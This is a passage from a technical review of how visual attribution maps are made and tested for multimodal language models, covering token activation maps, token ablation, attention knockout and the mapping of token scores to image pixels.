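|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", raw | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "sofa", raw | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| "lamp", raw | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "sofa", after subtraction | 0 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "lamp", after subtraction | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 |

For "sofa", $s$ is 62/68, or 0.91, and the subtraction removes the dog. For "lamp", the highest score moves from the sofa to the side table.

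The subtraction can also remove genuine evidence. If the next word were "fur", with a raw map of 6 on the dog and 1 on the sofa, subtracting the map for "dog" would leave only 0.1 on the dog. The map would be nearly blank even though "fur" refers to the dog.

The overlap in the raw maps probably arises because related words have similar rows in the output matrix and image tokens mix content from neighbouring objects. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* instead attributes the overlap to word-by-word generation, in which earlier words affect later ones. But the image tokens come before everything the assistant writes, so its earlier words can't affect the raw maps. The raw map for "fork" would be the same if "plate" had never appeared. The order of the words affects only TAM's subtraction. If the caption began with "a sofa", the map for "sofa" would keep its 6 on the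 dog.

TAM then applies a rank Gaussian filter to remove isolated bright spots. At each position, the filter sorts the nine values in a 3 by 3 window and averages them, with the most weight on the median and less on values further from it in rank. The more the values vary relative to their mean, the more evenly the weights are spread. If eight of the values are 1 and one is 9, an ordinary average gives 1.89, but the filter gives about 1.03. Finally, TAM sets any remaining negative values to zero.

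### Better maps or quieter ones

TAM's tests measure plausibility only, on the grounds that masking parts of the image would change the text the assistant writes. They use three scores:

- Obj-IoU applies an automatic threshold to the map of an object word and divides the area it shares with the object's outline by the area the two cover together.
- Func-IoU is the share of a function word's map that stays below a threshold taken from the nouns in the same caption, so a blank map scores 100%.
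- F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either of them is low.

The table gives the percentages for captions of COCO photographs, first for CAM and then for TAM.

| Model | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23.17 → 27.65 | 43.16 → 61.43 | 30.16 → 38.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 24.82 → 29.12 | 51.18 → 58.50 | 33.43 → 38.88 |
| InternVL2.5 2B | 15.94 → 21.38 | 45.62 → 65.10 | 23.63 → 32.19 |
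| InternVL2.5 4B | 18.23 → 21.76 | 40.95 → 63.12 | 25.23 → 32.36 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 14.59 → 19.98 | 64.41 → 66.53 | 23.80 → 30.73 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 21.23 → 27.37 | 51.93 → 68.44 | 30.14 → 39.10 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 22.51 → 28.13 | 42.44 → 71.85 | 29.42 → 40.43 |

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, improving either the object score or the function-word score alone would have raised F1-IoU to about 33.7, so each accounts for roughly half of the gain. On two other captioning datasets, the function-word score contributes more. Averaged over the seven models, Obj-IoU rose by 1.6 points on GranDf and 3.3 on OpenPSG, while Func-IoU rose by 27 and 34.

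On Qwen2-VL 2B, the subtraction alone raised Obj-IoU by 1.2 points and Func-IoU by 17. The filter alone raised Obj-IoU by 3.6 points but lowered Func-IoU. Together they raised Obj-IoU by 6.1 points. The choice of filter hardly matters, since an ordinary Gaussian filter gave an Obj-IoU of 26.6 instead of 27.4.

A blank map may not always be right for a function word, either. An assistant may well need the image to choose between "his" and "her", but the test counts pronouns as function words, so Func-IoU penalises a map that marks the person.

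The supplement also reports a placebo test, which replaces the target word's map with that of a random earlier word. Obj-IoU fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of its normal value. The paper presents this drop as evidence of a causal effect, but it shows only that the target word's map matches the object better than an earlier word's map does. A segmentation model with no connection to the assistant would pass the same test if it outlined each named object.

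### Several grids and a different subtraction

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) modifies TAM in two ways. First, it resizes the picture to 50%, 75% and 100% of its original size, makes a logit-lens map for the same word at each size, and averages the three maps. Each size divides the picture into patches differently, so the average depends less on where the patch boundaries fall.

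Second, they change the weights of the earlier words. They compare the 50 most probable next words at each earlier position with those at the target's position, and give more weight to positions where the two lists overlap less. TAM does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to related words.

The choice of weights has almost no effect on how well the maps locate objects. Without the resizing, Obj-IoU on Qwen2-VL 2B was 27.8 with equal weights, 27.4 with TAM's and 27.1 with the new ones. Func-IoU was 50, 68 and 91, respectively. Replacing TAM's weights with the new ones therefore raised F1-IoU from 39.1 to 41.8, even though the object maps got slightly worse. The new weights may work by subtracting a pattern that most words share, which would leave very little in the maps for function words.

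With both changes, F1-IoU reached 44.5 on Qwen2-VL 2B and 45.3 on LLaVA-1.5 7B. On both models, more than half of the gain over TAM came from function words. On InternVL2.5 2B, most of the gain came instead from Obj-IoU, which rose from 21.4 to 30.6. The full method took 1.93 seconds per image, compared with 1.61 for TAM.

Liang and colleagues also tested faithfulness on object words, using teacher forcing. On Qwen2-VL 2B, removing the 30% of the image that each method ranked highest lowered the word's log-probability by 1.96 with CAM, 2.18 with TAM and 2.40 with the new method. These drops divide the probability by about 7, 9 and 11. On InternVL2.5 8B, the drops were 0.48, 2.02 and 2.27, so cleaning up the raw map made it far more faithful on that model. The comparison included no gradient or ablation methods and no LLaVA model.

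### Where the maps fail

Chen and colleagues included TAM in their pointing game on object words in captions. The highest point of its map fell inside the object's box for 54% of words on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but only 18% on LLaVA-1.5 7B. With exact outlines instead of boxes, the rates were 41% and 14%.

On LLaVA-1.5, TAM's insertion score was 0.386 and its deletion score was 0.416. If both tests used the same fill, reversing its ranking of the regions would have given slightly better scores. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, TAM scored 0.577 on insertion and 0.317 on deletion. Both scores were better than the gradient-based iGOS++'s, although iGOS++ had more hits.

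Chen and colleagues attribute TAM's failure on LLaVA-1.5 to its reliance on activation maps, which may not have a strong causal link to the output. The criticism is fair, but it applies to Qwen2.5-VL too. It also doesn't explain why LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B scored almost the same Obj-IoU in TAM's own tests.

Some of the discrepancy may come from the pointing game, which scores only the highest point of a map. A map can cover much of the sofa and still peak elsewhere, for instance on one of the encoder sinks that Luo and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5. The LLaVA-1.5 hit rates are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests a sample of only 77 words, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

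A deeper reason may be that training usually scores only the predicted text, so nothing directly trains the final states of the image tokens to resemble the right words. How closely they resemble those words may vary between models.

The ranking of methods can also reverse when the test changes from plausibility to faithfulness. On COCO captions from Qwen2-VL 2B, TAM scored 27.4 on Obj-IoU and AttnLRP scored 9.9. In Gong and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, AttnLRP did much better than TAM on deletion and about equally well on insertion.

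Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026) extended the method from everyday objects to artworks in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*. They had Qwen2-VL 2B describe 1,000 popular paintings and used another language model to sort 12,878 phrases into types such as objects, style and mood. They then measured how widely each phrase's map spread, on a scale where 1 means evenly over the whole painting. The average was 0.953 for objects, 0.965 for style and 0.968 for mood. The order held for phrases of equal length, but the differences are smaller than the typical variation within each type, so the spread of a single map is weak evidence of its phrase's type.

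The model was right about 82% of the artists it named but only 28% of the titles. Neither the spread nor the strength of a map distinguished right names from wrong ones. Correct artist names drew a larger share of their activation from the image, rather than the text, than incorrect ones did (0.93 against 0.85), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for each painting's average. Fanelli and colleagues compared TAM's maps with outlines from SAM 3, a segmentation model. The average overlap for objects was only 0.23, even after they excluded the 35% of object phrases for which SAM 3 found nothing.

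### Readable content that the answer doesn't use

An image token can resemble a word that the model never used. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by asking about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When the model answered wrongly, they checked whether the right answer was still readable from the image tokens.

Their probe applies the logit lens to the object's tokens in every layer and ranks the correct word, such as "red", against alternatives such as "green". A small classifier trained on labelled examples combines the rankings. A second probe, whose best version uses attention, checks whether the model located the object. They estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6 7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL 7B. After allowing for mistakes by the probes, they put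 the lower bounds at 77.5% and 61.0%.

If the assistant calls a red traffic light green, a logit-lens map for "red" may still mark the light clearly, even though the answer didn't reflect that evidence. The side table's token may resemble "lamp" because tables and lamps often appear together, even if the assistant wrote the word because of the preceding text. Researchers also use logit-lens scores to flag objects that aren't in the picture, but a high score alone can't show what produced the word.

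Comparing a word with its alternatives helps with reading image tokens. For colours on LLaVA-1.6, the ranking probe distinguished correct from incorrect values with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A probe that used only the word's own probability reached 0.79. A map of how "red" ranks against other colours may therefore be more informative than a map of its raw score.

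To test whether the model could have used the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased the text tokens' attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence for the right answer, and 12% of those where they hadn't.

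## Replacing image tokens inside the model

An image token can contain the right answer without affecting what the assistant writes. A direct way to test for an effect is to overwrite chosen image tokens after they leave the projector and see whether the assistant still names an object in the image. Unlike masking pixels, this doesn't change the vision encoder's input.

### What to put in a token's place

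Removing a token from the sequence would shift the position of every token after it, so researchers usually keep the position and replace the vector. Neo and colleagues introduced the version that later studies copied. If $e_i$ is the projector's output for patch $i$, the decoder receives

$$e_i' = m_i\,\bar{e} + (1 - m_i)\,e_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens to be replaced and 0 for the rest, and $\bar{e}$ is the average image token over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Researchers call this replacement mean ablation.

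A vector of zeros is not a neutral replacement for an image token. In LLaVA-1.5, a zero vector has a zero key in the first layer, so its attention score is 0. Real tokens often have negative scores, so the zero vector can receive more attention than they do. Image tokens also have much larger norms than text tokens, which puts a zero vector far from any input the decoder was trained on.

The average token is closer to normal input but still differs from it, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length 0.71. A dog-shaped patch of identical tokens might also give the decoder evidence that something dog-shaped is missing.

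The effect of replacing an object's tokens can be compared with two controls. Replacing the same number of random tokens shows how much damage comes from the disruption alone. Replacing the tokens with the highest gradient-based scores shows whether the object's outline identifies the tokens the model relies on better than an attribution method does. The tokens in both controls are usually scattered, while an object's tokens form a compact patch, so replacing a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the picture would be a stricter control.

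### Removing a small object

Neo and colleagues used COCO photographs that each contained a single small object of the relevant kind. They kept only the photographs in which the assistant named the object in the original but not after they covered its pixels with noise. They did this to exclude objects the assistant could guess from the rest of the scene.

They then asked for a description of the image and asked whether the object was there. For a separate set of 100 pictures, they asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of correct answers that LLaVA-1.5 lost. A ring is a border one token wide around the object, and the long-vector tokens are those whose length is more than two standard deviations from the average.

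| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and one ring | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 |
| Long-vector tokens | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

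The object and its immediate surroundings matter far more than their size suggests. Replacing 33 tokens there did much more damage than replacing 250 random tokens, over 40% of the image. It also did more damage than replacing the 40 tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, so on this test the object's outline identified the important tokens better. LLaVA-Phi, which has a different language model, showed the same pattern.

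The percentages in the description and yes/no columns are all consistent with a sample of about 40 pictures, although the filtered dataset had 4,318. The large differences are convincing, but the small ones could easily be due to chance.

The tokens with long vectors resemble the encoder sinks that Luo and colleagues studied, so it makes sense that they contribute little to naming a small object.

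*GeoLLaVA-8K* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with LLaVA-1.5 on crops of satellite and aerial images. Replacing the object's tokens, 26.5 on average, made the model lose 34.9% of the objects in descriptions and 24.8% of the answers to questions. Replacing 30 random tokens made it lose 14.5% and 4.4%. The object's tokens still mattered most, but by a smaller margin than in the earlier test, and the long-vector tokens mattered more. Replacing fewer than four long-vector tokens made the model lose 18.1% of the objects in descriptions, compared with 6.7% for five random tokens.

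### Drawing a box and naming an object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, applied mean ablation to two tasks on 2,248 objects in COCO photographs. The first task was to write the coordinates of a box around a named object, and the second was to list every object in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories. Each cell gives the percentage of correct boxes, averaged over three levels of strictness, followed by the percentage of objects named.

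| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| Object | 5.9 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 31.4 | 11.3 / 33.2 |
| Object and one ring | 0.7 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 15.1 | 3.8 / 23.7 |
| Highest integrated gradients, similar number | 15.8 / 44.0 | 13.1 / 49.2 | 16.2 / 71.0 |
| Random, similar number | 35.1 / 56.6 | 45.3 / 63.9 | 70.5 / 83.0 |

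Without the object's tokens, the models kept about a sixth of their accuracy at drawing boxes, but between a third and a half at naming. Part of this gap is expected, since a rough idea of the object is enough to name it but not to draw an accurate box.

The model also uses the tokens differently in the two tasks. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens at the decoder's input, LLaVA-1.5 7B's box accuracy fell to 1.9%, but its naming accuracy rose slightly, to 62.4%. Naming seems to depend on what the tokens contain and hardly at all on their order. A region map for "dog" can therefore show which part of the picture supplied the evidence without showing that the model used the dog's position.

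The same experiments also show how easily tokens can substitute for each other. Replacing all of an object's tokens except a border one token wide lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's naming accuracy by just 2.8 points. InternVL3.5 has even more redundancy because it receives a small copy of the whole picture as well as detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens only in the small copy lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, and replacing them only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6, but replacing them in both lowered it by 50.1.

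Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two views as complementary rather than redundant. This is plausible for drawing boxes, since removing the object from the small copy alone lowered performance by 36.4 points. For naming, however, the views look redundant, because either one is usually enough. A region map that tests one view at a time would therefore give both low scores.

### Judging where two objects are

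An assistant can also answer a question about an object's position without the tokens it needs to draw a box around that object. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 614 photographs of simple arrangements, such as one household object to the left of another. The model chose the right relation from four options 96.1% of the time.

Replacing the tokens of the object being located lowered its box accuracy from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation only fell to 94.8%. Replacing as many random tokens gave a relation accuracy of 95.4%. Box accuracy for the other object hardly changed, which suggests that a compact patch of average tokens doesn't disrupt the whole picture. The results for LLaVA-1.5 7B are uninformative here because it was already at chance on the relation questions before any tokens were replaced.

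Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the coarse layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries. In support of this, adding a ring around the object lowered accuracy on the relation to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for random tokens.

But they replaced only one object at a time, and the model may infer the answer from the other one. If a mug stands near the right edge of a photograph that is supposed to show two objects, the missing object is probably on its left. The patch of average tokens may also mark where the object was. Replacing both objects at once would be a harder test.

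### Why the object's name can survive

An assistant may still name an object after the object's tokens are replaced because the rest of the scene suggests it. For example, a chewed toy on a sofa might be enough for it to answer "dog". Alternatively, the vision encoder may have copied information about the dog into other tokens before the replacement.

Comparing token replacement with removing the object from the picture can help separate these explanations. If the assistant still names the object after its tokens are replaced, but not after it is removed from the picture, the encoder probably spread the object's information to other tokens. Neo and colleagues' data allow this comparison because they kept only COCO pictures in which the assistant stopped naming the object once noise covered its pixels. When they replaced only the object's tokens, the assistant still named two-thirds of the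 objects in its descriptions. Also replacing one ring of surrounding tokens reduced this to 28%, so much of the remaining information was probably right next to the object. Some of it may also have come from patches at the object's edge that the outline missed.

Context probably plays a larger part in the results of Schaumlöffel and colleagues. They also painted the object out of the pictures, and the models still listed it in 27% to 45% of cases and said it was there in 56% to 70% when asked directly. The researchers tried to filter out such pictures, but the filter can't have used the listing task, because the models would then have named every object in the unaltered pictures, and they did not. Some of the 19% to 33% of objects that the models still identified after token replacement were therefore probably guesses from context.

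Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found more evidence that object information can end up elsewhere. They asked LLaVA models to name the main object in a picture, while repeatedly removing different sets of image tokens. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's logit from which tokens remain:

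$$\hat{\pi}(x) = \sum_i \theta_i x_i + b$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is intact and 0 if not, and $b$ is a constant. The coefficients $\theta_i$, arranged on the grid, form a region map. This method replaces tokens in many combinations, so it is less likely than one-at-a-time replacement to miss tokens that can substitute for each other, but it requires many runs of the model.

Some but not all of the tokens on the main object had high coefficients, as did a few background tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores global information in background tokens, or that the decoder uses these tokens for storage. How much information spreads probably depends on the encoder, since *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) reports that encoders differ in how well they keep different objects in separate tokens.

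As with the encoder sinks, a bright background token in such a map may hold information that came from the dog.

### Blocking attention instead of replacing tokens

Attention knockout can show which layers use an image token and which positions get information from it, which replacing the token at the input can't. It leaves the image tokens unchanged but stops chosen positions from attending to them in a band of layers. It does this by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the corresponding weights become zero.

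Blocking attention to image tokens also makes the softmax redistribute their weight among the remaining positions. If a head gave 60% of its attention to the blocked tokens, all its other weights grow by a factor of 2.5, which can itself disturb the answer. Kim and colleagues replace the image tokens' keys and values with averages instead of using plain knockout, partly because knockout produces a state unlike anything in an ordinary run.

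Neo and colleagues tried both replacement and knockout on their open-ended questions. Replacing the object's tokens and one ring of tokens around them left LLaVA-1.5 with about 13% of its correct answers. When they stopped the answer position from attending to these tokens in every layer, the model kept 67%. So most of the time the answer position didn't need to attend to the object's tokens directly, and the information must have reached it through other tokens.

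The direct link mattered most in the later middle layers. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the answers correct, while blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect.

### How image content reaches the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), traced the indirect route in LLaVA-1.5 13B, a 40-layer model. They asked it six types of question about scenes, blocked one kind of link in about nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

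Blocking the answer position's access to the image had almost no effect for most types of question. Blocking its access to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking the question's access to the image caused the largest drops, about 60% on average in the first few layers. For four of the six question types, it caused another drop of about 21% around layer 10.

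The early drop came mostly from patches outside the relevant objects, and the later one mostly from patches on them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question tokens first receive information about the whole image and then the details relevant to the question. The resulting information then passes to the answer position.

The order seems right, but the size of the early drop is harder to interpret. The patches outside the relevant objects usually make up most of the image, so blocking them also forces a large shift in attention. In addition, three of the six question types include the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", so the answer position only has to pick a word from the question, which favours the indirect route. The one type with a slight direct flow from the image consists of open questions, such as which part of the image the dog is in.

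Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found a similar route in InternVL2-76B, a much larger assistant. They asked it to describe 80 photographs, with and without knockout, and used another language model to compare the objects in the two sets of descriptions. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 if the lists of objects match and 0 if they have nothing in common. Even harmless changes gave about 0.8, because the comparison is imprecise.

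When Kaduri and colleagues stopped all the generated words from attending to the image, the score was still 0.4. The model could describe the main objects using only the information that the query, "describe the image", had taken from the image. In one example, it still mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel the pigeon was standing on. When they blocked the query from attending to the image instead, the score was zero, even though the generated words could still attend to the image. The model mostly replied that it couldn't describe images, so this result may depend more on whether the model detected that it had a picture than on how much visual detail the query stores.

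The stored description is fairly crude. When the model could use only the query tokens from "describe the image", it correctly answered 73.5% of yes/no questions about the type of scene, but did no better than chance on colours and counts.

Attention to the image mattered most in the middle layers. When Kaduri and colleagues allowed it only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the scores were 0.75 to 0.81, about as high as the test could measure. In those layers, attention from words for specific objects also tended to fall on the objects they named. In layers 30 to 40, it peaked on the object or within one token of it in 72.8% of cases.

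Other models put the transfer at different depths. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a model on a picture with the object painted out, then inserted the output of one attention head from a run on the original picture. They measured how much of the difference this restored:

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

where $P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer. If the perplexity is 5 without the object, 1 with it and 3 after the insertion, the head restores half the difference. The heads that restored the most were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5.

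Researchers disagree about which text tokens receive the image content. Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 7B it went to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, including the final colon, and hardly any went to the question words. Allowing only the marker tokens to receive image content preserved 97.7% of the logit that the most important heads accounted for. The task may explain the difference, since "What is the main object in the image?" doesn't name anything to look for in the image. By keeping only the most important heads, Kim and colleagues may also have excluded some of the broad early transfer that Zhang and colleagues measured.

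### What a map of direct links misses

Suppose an assistant answers "dog" with a probability of 0.90 when asked what is on the sofa. Blocking the answer position from the image lowers this to 0.85, but replacing the dog's tokens lowers it to 0.10. These numbers are invented, but Neo and colleagues found this pattern. A map of direct links can explain only the 0.05 drop, because the rest of the evidence reached the answer through text tokens.

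Raw attention from the answer position, DEX-AR and the map in Saliency-R1 all have this problem, because they consider only the information that reaches that position directly. T-MM, GLIMPSE and AttnLRP trace relevance through the tokens in between, so they can in principle recover the indirect route. Replacing image tokens at the input captures the combined effect of every route through the decoder, but doesn't separate them.

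Direct maps should work better for words that need fine detail. But *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in long answers, attention to the image peaks early and then falls as the model relies more on its own text. That text is another indirect route from the image to later words.

Strong attention late in the network does not guarantee a direct contribution either. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) describes assistants that process video and sound, in which attention to video spikes at layer 31 even though no audio-visual information flows through those late layers. The spike falls mostly on attention sinks.

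The order of the prompt can determine whether the direct link from the image to the answer position matters. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested Qwen3-VL 8B on 250 pairs of yes/no questions. When the question came after the image, blocking the answer position from attending to the image in every layer didn't change the accuracy. When the question came first, the same block lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. In that order, the causal mask prevents the question tokens from attending to the image, so they can't pass its content on to the answer position.

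Putting the question first might therefore make direct maps more informative, but it also changes the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Qwen3-VL became less accurate, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything.

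## From token scores back to pixels

Most of the methods so far give one score per image token, and we still have to match each score to its pixels. This is easy for LLaVA-1.5, whose 576 scores fill a 24 by 24 grid row by row. Score 30, counting from zero, goes in the second row and seventh column. Most newer assistants merge patches, cut the image into tiles, or do both, so arranging their scores the same way would put them in the wrong places.

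### Merged patches

InternVL merges patches to keep the sequence short. Its encoder, described in *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), takes tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and divides each into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 vectors. Pixel shuffle then joins the four vectors in each 2 by 2 block end to end, and the projector turns each joined vector into one token. The result is a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens per tile, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

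Qwen2-VL does much the same without fixed tiles. Its encoder takes pictures of any size, and a small network compresses each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token (Wang, Bai and colleagues, *Qwen2-VL*, 2024). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches and so 64 tokens, which fill 66 positions with the start and end markers. If a script counts the start marker as the first image token, the whole map shifts by one cell. Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 pixels, so its tokens are 32 pixels wide. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 by 896 picture becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL.

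| Assistant | Input in pixels | Image tokens | Width of a token in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 896 × 896 | 1,024 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 × 896 | 784 | 32 |
| InternVL, one tile | 448 × 448 | 256 | 28 |

A map of token scores can't separate two things inside one token, so a dog's collar and its name tag get the same score if they fall in the same 28-pixel square. Only an object at least about 56 pixels wide and tall is certain to fill a whole token, because the grid may cut it anywhere. For the same reason, two objects may merge into one blob if the gap between them is narrower than that.

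These are pixels of the resized picture, which can be much smaller than the original. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph 4,000 pixels wide to 336, each token covers 167 original pixels across. Each InternVL token covers 250 original pixels across if the model uses a single tile, but about 63 if it cuts the photograph into four tiles across and three down. For the Qwen models, the width each token covers depends on a limit that the user can change. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) varied this limit so that Qwen3-VL 8B received between 64 and 16,384 tokens. For a square picture, the map would range from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128.

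Enlarging the picture therefore gives a finer map, but it can also change the answer. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three assistants pictures reduced to about a seventeenth of their original pixels. They collected the questions an assistant got wrong at first but right after it received a sharp crop of the relevant region. Enlarging that region from the reduced picture, without adding any detail, fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, while enlarging a random region the same way fixed 1% to 3%. A map made on an enlarged picture may therefore explain an answer the assistant would not have given to the picture at its original size.

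Gradient methods can divide a merged token's score among its four patches without enlarging the score map. Pixel shuffle joins the four patch vectors end to end in one long vector, so each patch's part has its own gradient. Attention weights don't allow this division because the decoder attends only to the merged token as a whole.

### Tiles and thumbnails

LLaVA-NeXT keeps LLaVA-1.5's small encoder but runs it on several 336-pixel tiles and a thumbnail of the whole picture. Hugging Face's *LLaVA-NeXT* page lists inputs of up to 672 by 672, 336 by 1,344 or 1,344 by 336 pixels. For the square format, *CoViST* (2026) counts 576 thumbnail tokens, 2,304 tile tokens (48 by 48) and 48 line-break tokens. The total is 2,928, or 2,880 without the line-break tokens.

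The order of these tokens matters for drawing the map. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has code based on LLaVA's own that puts the thumbnail first, stitches the tiles into one large grid, and adds a line-break token at the end of each row. A row of the square format therefore takes up 49 positions. If a script reshapes the sequence into rows of 48, each row starts one cell further right than the row above, and a vertical lamp post appears diagonal.

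The same code removes tokens that fall on padding. If it fits a photograph of 1,200 by 800 pixels into the square format, the photograph shrinks to 672 by 448, leaving a blank bar of 112 pixels, or eight rows of tokens, above and below. The code drops these 16 rows and keeps 32 rows of 48 tokens, so the sequence has 576 + 1,536 + 32 = 2,144 tokens. Since it can drop only whole rows or columns, tokens at the edge of other pictures may still be partly padding. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't drop padding tokens. If its code pads this photograph to a square, 192 of the 576 tokens represent blank bars, and cropping the bars off the map hides any scores those tokens received.

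InternVL stretches the picture instead of padding it. In its developers' example, it resizes a picture of 800 by 1,300 pixels to 896 by 1,344 and splits it into two columns and three rows of tiles. Each tile token then covers about 25 by 27 pixels of the original picture. The thumbnail is the whole picture resized to 448 by 448, so each of its tokens covers 50 by 81 original pixels.

According to Ge and colleagues, InternVL3 lists its tokens tile by tile, with the thumbnail last. If $C$ is the number of tile columns, and $x$ and $y$ are the column and row of a cell in the stitched grid, counted from zero, the token's position is

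$$256\left(C\left\lfloor \frac{y}{16} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{x}{16} \right\rfloor\right) + 16\,(y \bmod 16) + (x \bmod 16)$$

The pixel 510 across and 700 down in the original image falls in column 20 and row 25. Its tile token is number 256 × 3 + 16 × 9 + 4 = 916. The pixel is also in column 10 and row 8 of the thumbnail, which is token 1,536 + 16 × 8 + 10 = 1,674. Code written for LLaVA-NeXT would read the tokens in rows of 32 and spread the top-left tile over the full width of the picture.

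Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, add another complication. Their assistant cuts the picture into $a \times b$ crops of 384 pixels, each with $T = 729$ tokens in a 27 by 27 grid, and adds a resized copy of the whole. If the total exceeds a limit $\tau$, the assistant shrinks every grid by bilinear interpolation:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tau}{ab + 1} \quad \text{if} \quad (ab + 1)\,T > \tau$$

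If the limit were 7,290 tokens, a picture cut into 16 crops would start with 17 × 729 = 12,393 tokens and keep about 429 per crop, roughly a 21 by 21 grid. Each remaining token blends up to four of the old ones, so neighbouring tokens overlap. The number of crops varies with the picture under this scheme, although Hugging Face's *LLaVA-OneVision* page describes the method as splitting the image into nine patches. It is therefore safer to take the layout from the processed image than to assume it.

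### Combining scores for the same pixel

With tiles and a thumbnail, every pixel has at least two scores, and the choice of how to combine them can change which region looks most important. In the square LLaVA-NeXT format, one thumbnail token covers the same area as four tile tokens. Suppose an assistant reads a dog's name from the tag on its collar, and an attribution method gives these invented scores:

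- On the dog's flank, the thumbnail token scores 0.40 and the four tile tokens score 0.02 each.
- Around the collar, the thumbnail token scores 0.08, the tile token on the tag scores 0.20, and the other three score zero.

One way to combine them is to spread each score evenly over the pixels its token covers, then add. If $R_i$ is the set of pixels under token $i$ and $s_i$ is its score, pixel $p$ gets

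$$m(p) = \sum_{i\,:\,p \in R_i} \frac{s_i}{|R_i|}$$

The table compares this with simpler rules, using the area of one tile token as the unit.

| Rule | Flank | Tag | Fur beside the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, then add | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Plain sum | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Maximum | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Tiles only | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The plain sum, average and maximum all make the flank brightest, because they count each thumbnail score once for every tile token under it. The plain sum and the average give identical overlays once the plotting code rescales the colours. Spreading keeps the totals correct, at 0.48 for the flank and 0.28 for the collar area, but makes the tag the brightest spot. Using only the tiles gives the sharpest map, but here it discards 63% of the total score.

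Spreading suits scores with a meaningful total, such as shares of attention or the relevance that LRP assigns. It makes less sense for logit-lens scores, which measure how much a token resembles a word. If a thumbnail token and a tile token both resemble "dog", averaging their scores is more reasonable than adding them.

None of these rules fixes scores obtained by replacing one token at a time, because the thumbnail and the tiles can often substitute for each other, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues found with InternVL3.5. Replacing every token that overlaps a chosen region of the image, in all views at once, solves this problem.

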